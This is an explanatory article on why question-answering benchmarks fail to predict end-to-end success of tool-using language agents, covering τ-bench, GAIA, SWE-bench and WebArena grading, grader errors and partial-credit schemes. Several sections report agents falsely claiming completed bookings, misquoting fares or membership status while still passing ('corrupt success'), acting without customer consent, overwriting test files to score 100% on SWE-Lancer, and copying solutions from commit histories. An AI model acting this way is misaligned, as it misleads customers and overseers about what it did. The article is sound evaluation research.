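# Why question-answering benchmarks miss end-to-end task success for tool-using language agents

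## What a question test and a tool task each ask of a model

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers compare these models using standard tests called benchmarks. For years, most benchmarks resembled school exams, in which the model answered written questions and a program checked its answers against a key. Developers now also connect models to search engines, databases and other software, and give them whole jobs, such as fixing a bug or handling a customer's refund. A model can do very well on the exams and still fail to finish the job. Researchers have studied how often this happens and how well exam scores predict success on such jobs, with mixed results.

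### Question-answering benchmarks

A question-answering (QA) benchmark is a set of self-contained questions and a program that checks the model's single answer to each against a key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the standard example. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

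The prompt names the subject, shows up to five sample questions with their answers, gives the new question, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the scoring program counts the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the share of questions where that letter matches the key. The prompt contains everything the model will get, and a wrong answer loses one mark and affects nothing else. Some evaluators let the model write out its answer instead, which adds a small formatting requirement. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, gives no credit on one QA benchmark unless the answer appears as "Answer:" plus a letter.

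In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and researchers wanted harder questions. GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, supplied 448 of them in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a summary of how the test works. Experts in each field wrote questions meant to resist a web search, and skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, after more than half an hour per question with the web open. Experts in the right field got 65%. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. (Evaluators sometimes quote the 65% beside Diamond scores. It describes the full set, and makes a poor human baseline for questions chosen because the experts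 got them right.)

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, six leading models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, reports a slightly higher 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra from its own runs on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. With little room left for scores to rise, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its overall index that September as "saturated" and added a test of office projects that agents carry out. Vals AI has also stopped running the test on new models, and its *GPQA Diamond* page is now an archive.

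Question-answering scores can miss the gap between stating a rule and acting on it. The MMLU paper reports that GPT-3 could correctly state the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the model knew about the rule but did not reliably know how to apply it. Current models get sums like that right, but the gap reappears in a larger form when a model has to do a job.

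### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described a version of the loop that much later work has followed:

1. The model receives an instruction and a list of the tools it may use.
2. It writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs, such as a search term or a booking number.
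3. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text.
4. The model reads the result along with everything that came before it, and chooses the next action. It may first write out some reasoning, which changes nothing outside the model's own text.
5. The loop ends when the model gives a finishing command or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

At step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which contains its observations *o* and earlier actions *a*. A QA benchmark is the special case with one observation and one action. In every longer case, the model's earlier actions help determine what it observes next.

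An agent's environment is whatever its actions read and change, such as a database, a website, a file system or a program. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a database for a fictional airline, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot look at this database directly. It has thirteen tools, six of which can change the records, and it learns what a call did from the text that comes back. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agent research, treat this partial view as a defining feature of such environments. The true state of the environment exists apart from the agent's context, and the agent has to infer it from what the tools return.

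The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits on steps. It can matter a good deal on long jobs, where the text eventually exceeds what the model can hold in view at once. OpenAI's coding harness used to handle this by summarizing the work so far, and the company acknowledges that each summary could lose details, such as why an earlier fix had failed. The newer version lets the model keep notes and search its older text. The same model could therefore finish more jobs with the newer harness.

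The full record of an agent's actions, and of what the environment returned, is its trajectory.

### One request, as a question and as a task

Suppose an airline lets passengers with standard tickets move to another flight up to 24 hours after the original departure, for a $60 fee charged to the card that paid for the ticket. It doesn't allow changes to basic tickets.

As an exam item, this becomes the question "May this fare be changed after departure?" The model is told that the ticket is standard and the flight left three hours ago, and it chooses from four options. It gets the mark if it picks "yes, within 24 hours, for a fee".

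As a task, it begins with a message from a customer who missed the morning flight to Denver and wants to go tonight. The message has no booking number and does not mention the type of ticket. The agent has to do the following:

1. Find the booking. The customer has two, one for the missed flight and one for a trip in the spring.
2. Check the rule. This means reading the ticket type and departure time from the booking, then finding the part of the airline's policy that covers them.
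3. Refuse or rebook. With a basic ticket, the agent should decline and leave the records alone. This customer has a standard ticket, so the agent finds a seat for tonight, states the price, waits for a yes, and moves the booking.
4. Charge the right card. There are two on file, and only one of them paid for the ticket.
5. Tell the customer what has changed and what it cost, and stop.

The usual standard for such tasks is end-to-end success, which means every requirement must hold when the agent stops. Here, the customer must have one seat on tonight's flight, one $60 charge on the correct card, an unchanged spring trip, and accurate information. The exam item covers only part of step 2.

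The example is invented, but it closely resembles a τ-bench airline task in which a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, and the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and booking again.

### What the task needs that the question does not

Much of the agent's extra work is gathering information. The exam question includes the ticket type and departure time, whereas the agent must notice that it lacks them and decide whether to ask the customer or look in the database.

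The model must also write calls that the software will accept. A booking tool requires a flight number and a date in a fixed format, so it would not accept "tonight's flight to Denver." Early benchmarks for tool use often tested only this skill. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field moved from checking that single calls were valid to checking whether agents completed whole tasks.

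The agent must then use what the tool returns, which may be empty, irrelevant or an error message. ReAct reviewed 50 of its agent's failed attempts at trivia-style questions and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, from which the agent had trouble recovering. Current models recover far better than that 2022 model, but a test question has no equivalent of a failed search.

A tool task also requires the agent to track state. Once the agent has moved the booking, the morning seat is gone, and any plan that relies on that seat is out of date. The agent must also remember at step 4 which card it saw at step 1.

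Some mistakes cannot be undone. In the retail half of τ-bench, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so an agent that acts before the customer has given the whole request may use up the only chance. The environment also does not catch every mistake. The τ-bench airline tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, and an agent that sees the error can try again. But the agent fills in how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool does not check that number against the baggage policy. In the fare change, both cards are in the customer's profile, so a charge to the wrong one would also go through without warning.

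Finally, the agent must stop at the right point. It can stop too early, with the seat booked and the fee unpaid, or continue too long and charge the fee twice. The ReAct agent tended to repeat its previous thought and action until it ran out of steps. An agent can also report success without having achieved it. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the task succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

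The exam item is still relevant to the tool task. If the model misremembers or misreads the rule at step 2, everything after it goes wrong, even if its tool calls are well formed. So there is good reason to expect the two kinds of score to be related, though how strongly is disputed.

### When an agent only has to answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has features of both a question test and a tool task. It contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One of the easier ones is about the enrollment figure that a US government website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients; the answer is 90. To answer a hard one, the solver must identify one of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, look up that astronaut's training group, and work out which member spent the least time in space. The hardest questions can take any number of steps and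 tools. In 2023, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. The GAIA page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard now lists fifteen agents with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%.

A system working on a GAIA task behaves like an agent, since it browses, opens files and runs code, but it is scored as it would be on a QA benchmark. A program compares one short final answer with a key, allowing for small differences in format. The score does not depend on how the agent reached the answer, and Mialon and colleagues accept that one model might remember a fact that another would have to look up. They also left out any task that involves posting a comment or booking a meeting, so GAIA does not test for errors such as charging the wrong card.

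"QA versus agent" therefore combines two distinctions: whether the model uses tools, and whether the grader (the program, model or person that decides if the attempt succeeded) checks a final answer or the state in which the agent left the environment. In MMLU, the model answers without tools. In GAIA, it uses tools but is still graded on its answer, while in τ-bench it uses tools and is graded on the resulting database. The same questions can move from the first group to the second if the model is given tools, as in the "with tools" row of OpenAI's table for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. If a study finds that QA scores closely agree with "agent" scores, its agent tasks may be like those in GAIA, which are also scored on answers, so the result may not hold for agents that change records.

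GAIA results also show that an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA with fourteen models and two harnesses. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one harness, at a total cost of $666, and 57.6% in the other, at $1,686. Part of that gap may come from a higher reasoning setting in the better run. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher in the first harness on its low setting (58.2%) than in the second on its high one (55.8%), which a difference in reasoning effort would not explain. That margin is about four questions out of 165, so it is weak evidence on its own.

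### Three versions of the question

Whether QA scores "track" agent ability can mean at least three things, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

- Ranking: do the two tests put the same models in the same order? The usual measure is rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
- Prediction: given a new model's QA score, how close can a forecaster get to its agent score before anyone runs the agent test? The natural measure is the size of the error, in percentage points.
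- Level: does a high score on the QA benchmark imply a high score on the agent benchmark?

Five models in OpenAI's table have scores on both GPQA Diamond and AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, agents complete workflows across simulated business applications.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 41.4% |
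| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 17.4% |

The same models rank first and last on GPQA and AutomationBench, but the order in the middle differs. The rank correlation is about 0.67, though with only five models a single swap would change it a lot. GPQA looks less useful for predicting AutomationBench scores. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points on GPQA, which is about two questions, but trails it by 13.3 points on AutomationBench. Every model scores above 92% on GPQA and below 42% on AutomationBench.

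That last comparison is the easiest to overinterpret. A benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it, and easier workflows could have raised every number in the right-hand column without changing the order of the models. The scores also change quickly. A couple of months later, Google DeepMind published a results table in which its Gemini 4 Carbon model scored 53.9% on AutomationBench. The table no longer included GPQA.

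## How an agent's success is decided, and how often the decision is wrong

An agent's score is usually the share of attempts that a grader passes. Checking a multiple-choice answer against a key takes one line of code, but deciding whether an agent changed a customer's flight properly is much harder. Graders can pass an agent that did not do the job (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false failure). Reviewers have found both errors in widely used benchmarks, often enough to affect comparisons between agent scores and QA scores.

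Most agent benchmarks judge success by one or more of five methods: matching a final answer, comparing databases, running hidden tests, checking websites, and applying a rubric.

### Matching a final answer

The simplest graders compare the agent's last message with an answer key, as GAIA does. If the whole message has to match the key, the grader may reject a correct answer because of its wording. Searching for the key anywhere in the message rejects fewer correct answers. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can also pass an agent that lists every possible answer, or one that says the right answer is wrong.

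Neither version checks the environment, so an agent that deletes an important file along the way can still get full marks.

### Comparing databases

When the job is to change records, the grader can look at the records. Each τ-bench task has a hidden instruction for a simulated customer, played by a language model, and a hidden list of the changes that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, the grader calculates:

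reward = database match × required information

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every piece of text on a short list, which may be empty.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, refund the right credit card, change nothing else, and mention "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up whatever it likes and word its messages freely.

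This method needs every task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the customers' instructions to rule out alternatives, for example by naming a preferred payment method. They ran a GPT-4-turbo agent more than 40 times on each retail task and checked the tasks it rarely or never passed for mistakes. When they reviewed 40 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, they still found four caused by typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

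Comparing the whole database catches changes that nobody asked for, such as a cancelled spring trip, but some benchmarks check less. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, the grader checks only the parts of the system relevant to the task, so it could miss damage elsewhere. In AppWorld, agents write programs to operate everyday apps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld's grader as a set of tests covering both completion and unintended changes.

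A database comparison gives little information about how the agent reached its result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the store's policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. The comparison also leaves out calls that the software rejected. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent that wrote a plan and then followed it. On a sample of 200 function-calling tasks, it reached the right result 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. An agent that corrects a rejected call has still finished the job, so its run is not a false pass. Invalid calls would matter more where a failed attempt costs money or needs a person to step in.

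### Running hidden tests

Software benchmarks can run the agent's code. SWE-bench Verified, described in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass. It also runs tests that passed before, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

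Tests can only catch the errors they cover. In one SWE-bench task, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn mishandles missing values. The test data has two columns, *x* and *y*, with values missing from the same rows. An agent submitted a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. That patch passes the test but would fail on ordinary data with a value missing from only one column.

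Tests can also be too strict. They were written to check one particular fix, and may reject another that works just as well but uses a different function name or warning message. Even a well-designed test doesn't show whether the project's maintainers would accept the code, which researchers have studied separately.

### Checking websites

WebArena gives agents working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. Its graders check answers to questions by matching text or by asking a language model whether the answer agrees with the key. For tasks that change something, they check the resulting page or stored data.

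One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes of walking and 8 minutes of driving, a total of 53 minutes, and the model acting as judge marked this correct. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose answer key was "N/A".

Checks that depend on live websites can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions.

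### Applying a rubric

Some jobs, such as writing a report, have no single correct result. For these, a person or another model can judge the result against a list of requirements, called a rubric. A rubric can also cover the agent's conduct, such as whether it explained a fee honestly.

A judge can be wrong about whether an agent succeeded. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently, favored their own output, or were sensitive to the order of the answers. Human judges are slower and more expensive, and experts also disagree.

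### The fare change under two graders

In the example of the customer who missed the morning flight to Denver, a grader might look for tonight's flight number and "$60" in the agent's final message. An agent could pass this check by claiming to have changed the flight when it had never touched the booking. A database comparison would catch this, because the seat would be missing, and would also catch a fee charged to the wrong card.

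Suppose the airline's policy tells agents to state the price and get the customer's agreement before charging them. An agent finds a seat, moves the booking and charges $60 to the right card without asking. The agent still passes because every record matches the target.

The comparison could also fail a good agent. Perhaps the customer is happy with either of two flights tonight, but the target database shows a booking only on the later one. An agent that books the earlier flight, with the customer's approval, scores zero.

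### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state but violates a rule or misinforms the customer. In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. The agent, running Mistral-Large-3, gave the original fare as $131, although its tool had returned $161. It then estimated the new fare without looking it up and quoted a difference of $69. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card, but the tool charged the card $209. The agent mentioned the $209 afterwards, and the simulated customer did not object. The run passed because the target database contained the same upgrade, charged to the same gift card.

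To measure how common this is, Cao and colleagues ran three models four times each on every airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged the full record of each run, given the policy and the correct solution. A pass counted only if the agent also met six conditions: follow the policy, describe it accurately, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer the customer's questions.

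| Model | Domain | Passed τ-bench | Also met all six conditions | Corrupt share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The conditions changed the ranking as well as the scores. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 7 points on the standard measure and trailed it by 11 on the stricter one.

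Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt airline cases by hand and confirmed 124 of them. This is good evidence that most of the judge's flags were correct, but a review of flagged runs cannot show how many other corrupt cases the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have improved its figures.

The shares in the table depend on a broad definition of a corrupt pass. An agent that misstates a baggage rule fails the conditions even if it does everything else correctly. In 50 of the 131 airline cases, the agent did or offered something against the policy. If only those cases counted, the corrupt share of airline passes would be roughly 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 29% for Mistral-Large-3.

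However, the narrower count leaves out some serious errors. In one run that passed, a Kimi-K2-Thinking agent moved a customer to the right flight but said that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. In another passing run, a GPT-5 agent looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found that she had a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member when it handed her over to human staff.

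The same review turned up a case in which τ-bench would have penalized good service. A customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. GPT-5 correctly refused all three and offered a new booking, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The grader passed the run because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, the database would not have matched the target, and the run would have failed.

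### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions that a sound benchmark has to meet:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded.

τ-bench has trouble with task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database alone. An agent that returns nothing at all therefore passes every one of these tasks, every time. Its 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which outputs the entire database, scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, because its output also happens to contain some of the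 required text.

Published airline scores are not necessarily 38 points too high, because GPT-4o scored lower than the do-nothing agent and so must have failed some of the tasks that an agent would pass by doing nothing. But passing one of these tasks is weak evidence that an agent has read and understood the airline's rules.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist for benchmark designers. To protect task validity, designers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and ideally supply a program that solves every task. To protect outcome validity, they should allow for every acceptable end state and check the parts of the environment that should stay the same. A third part of the checklist covers reporting. Designers should report the score of a trivial agent, which would have exposed the τ-bench problem.

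They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also used it to revise an eleventh, CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build. The errors they measured vary greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect on measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | A cheating agent can score 100% |
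| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | A "SLEEP" command in the log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites have changed since release | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

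The SWE-Lancer result shows that an agent could cheat undetected, but not that any agent on the leaderboard did. The review covers the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and their designers may have fixed some of the problems since.

### The SWE-bench audits

Views of SWE-bench Verified have worsened over time. In June 2025, Brand and Denain looked at 40 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate study which found that agents had passed about 5% of the tasks with incorrect patches. These false passes inflated scores by only about two points, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

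OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, a figure quoted in Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling*. That is about 82 problems. Even if the other 362 were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, well above the earlier estimate, although the two reviews may not have applied the same standard. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

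A few months later, OpenAI audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The audit had three parts:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher reviewed their findings and made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
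3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

These flaws can make a competent agent fail. Some tests are overly strict and require details that the instructions never mention, while some instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce or point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The flaws can also let an incomplete solution pass, because some tests cover too little of the requested feature. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

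Only flagged tasks received a full review, so the real number of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI also has a stake in the result because it competes on these benchmarks. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar conclusion from an audit of the full set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That figure covers only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, so it should be lower than a count that also includes tests with poor coverage.

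The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but only about 73% of the tasks appear to be sound by the agent-assisted count, and 66% by the engineers'. A model scoring 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark on the first count and 14% on the second.

Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a model might guess the function name that a strict test expects or write a complete solution where an incomplete one would have passed. Others may come from memory. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they knew about requirements that the instructions left out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding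 that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI has since retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

The rise in scores probably includes a lot of real progress, since the same flawed tests were used at the start and the end, but it is hard to say how much.

### The WebArena-Lite review

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks taken from WebArena. Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on all of them in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written task guidance. They then reviewed every run that the automatic grader had marked as a failure. They changed a failure to a success only when the final answer or the recorded state of the website showed that the agent had completed the task. They did not accept the agent's claim to have finished as evidence.

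In each setting, between 9 and 14 false failures were found, meaning successful runs that the grader had rejected. Correcting them raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the worst case, the grader had rejected 14 of 57 successful runs, or about a quarter. Often the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format. In other runs, the grader missed a successful change to the website, or the agent got a valid result and then ended the run with an incompatible command.

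Most of the failures were real. On one task, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, and the reviewers still counted this as a failure. Even after the corrections, GPT 5.5 succeeded on only 35% to 38% of tasks.

Gan and colleagues did not review the runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise scores. The closest available estimate of false passes is the 1.4–5.2% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues found on WebArena. That estimate comes from different agents and an earlier date, so subtracting it from Gan and colleagues' correction would not give a reliable net error.

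The false failures were also spread unevenly, which hid a small difference between runs with and without the written guidance. With a limit of 15 steps, the automatic grader passed 49 runs in each group. After the review, the totals were 61 with guidance and 58 without, though a difference of three tasks is too small to show that guidance helps.

### Answer keys contain errors too

Answer keys can also be wrong. In BIRD, a model turns a question in plain English into a database query, and the grader compares the query's results with those of a reference query. Zhu and colleagues classify BIRD as an agent benchmark, but it resembles a QA test because it checks one output against one key. They reviewed 500 tasks and estimate that 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong.

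They then estimate what this does to scores. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and a wrong key always reverses the correct mark, a reported score of *p* becomes:

corrected score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

The top system's score falls from 74.9% to about 69%. With sampling error included, its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. The formula is less convincing for weak systems. It raises a score of 6.3% to about 16%, on the assumption that an answer that disagrees with a wrong key is right, but a weak system's answer would more often be wrong in a different way.

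Errors in the answer key matter most when models' scores are close, as they now are on GPQA Diamond. Only about seven questions separate the highest and lowest scores in OpenAI's table, so a handful of wrong answers in the key could change the ranking. Still, a QA key is easier to check than an agent benchmark, because the reviewer needs to examine only the questions and their answers. Checking an agent benchmark also means inspecting tools, a simulated customer and a changing environment.

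### How grading errors affect the gap

A little algebra shows why grading errors can either widen or narrow the gap between QA and agent scores. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which an agent really succeeds, *f* the share of real successes that the grader rejects, and *g* the share of real failures that it passes. Then:

measured score = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of successes and passes 5% of failures. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will score 12.5%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will score 65%. The same grader can overstate a weak agent's ability and understate a strong agent's. As agents improve, wrongly rejected successes lower the score by more, so a benchmark can seem to have more room for progress than it does.

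When a model scores much higher on questions than on agent tasks, grading errors may explain part of the gap. Correcting the false failures in WebArena-Lite would narrow the gap by 5 to 8 points, while removing corrupt successes from τ-bench would widen it. Errors as large as WebArena-Lite's could explain only a small part of a 50-point gap, but the problems in OSWorld's Chrome section are large enough to explain much more.

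Rankings are more robust if *f* and *g* are the same for all models and add up to less than 1. The models then stay in the same order, although the differences between them shrink. In the example above, a real difference of 10 points would show up as 7.5. The order can change when errors affect some models more than others, for instance because one model tends to answer in an unexpected format or has memorized the original bug fixes. A weak correlation between QA and agent scores could then be partly due to grading errors, even if the abilities are closely related.

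## How partial credit is computed and what it hides

Pass-or-fail grading loses information even when every grade is correct. If a task has ten requirements, an agent that meets nine scores 0, the same as an agent that never starts. Partial credit is meant to fix this. Benchmark designers divide each task into checkpoints, which are intermediate requirements that a grader can check separately, and score each attempt between 0 and 1.

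*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three failed runs of one sales-analysis task. The runs met three, five and nine of the nine items on the task's checklist, but all three get the same pass-or-fail score.

Partial credit matters most when nearly every attempt fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks written by engineers. Four of the models got full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so that measure barely separates them. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three.

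### How benchmarks calculate it

The simplest version is a weighted average. If checkpoint *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and the grader gives it a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, then:

partial credit = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, reports both this average and the share of tasks on which every check passed.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a "progress rate" that follows an agent during an attempt. They divided each goal into *K* subgoals. After step *t*, the progress rate is:

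*r*ₜ = the highest value so far of (1/*K*) Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of the environment after step *i*, and *f* is 1 if that state satisfies subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 otherwise. In one household task, the agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. The four subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For a task such as editing a spreadsheet, *f* can instead measure how closely the current table resembles the finished one.

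Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, wanted to give credit for progress while still rewarding agents for finishing. Their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and its formula is:

partial credit = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

The fare change could have five checkpoints worth one point each: find the right booking, put the customer on tonight's flight, leave the spring trip alone, charge the right card, and give the customer accurate information. An agent that only gets the card wrong earns four of the five points, and its score is half that fraction, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. An attempt that misses any checkpoint always scores below 0.50.

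*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, also accounts for dependencies between a task's requirements by arranging them in a graph. If one requirement fails, the grader also fails any that depend on it, and the score is the share of requirements that still pass. In the fare change, the requirement for an accurate final message could depend on the seat having been moved. An agent that named the right flight and price without changing the booking would then get no credit for its message.

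Experts usually write the checkpoints by hand, which is slow. Qin and colleagues automated much of the work. In their method, a language model writes a checklist from the task's instructions and its official grader, following rules that people set in advance. A second model then reads the log of an attempt and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". The score is the number of "yes" items divided by the total number of "yes" and "no" items.

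An optional last step adds the official grader's result as one more item. In the best of the three sales-analysis runs, the log supported all nine items, but the grader rejected the saved file, so the extra item lowers the run's score from 1.00 to 0.90.

### One attempt, four scores

The same attempt can get very different partial scores, as the KNOWS benchmark shows. The benchmark, introduced in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and turns the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An average task has about six checkpoints, which contain about 25 smaller steps in total.

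Imagine a simpler slide-deck task with three checkpoints. The title slide has two steps, the summary slide has two and the main slides have six. An agent gets two, one and five of them right. KNOWS would give it these four scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 1 only if all ten steps are correct | 0 |
| Successful checkpoints | 1 of 3 checkpoints fully correct | 0.33 |
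| Average checkpoint fraction | (2/2 + 1/2 + 5/6) / 3 | 0.78 |
| Step fraction | (2 + 1 + 5) / (2 + 2 + 6) | 0.80 |

The successful-checkpoints score is still all-or-nothing, but for each checkpoint instead of the whole task. The last two scores differ because the step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps.

### How far apart the scores lie

A completed attempt has a partial score of 1. If an agent completes a share *p* of its attempts and earns an average of *m* on the ones it fails, then:

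average partial credit = *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*

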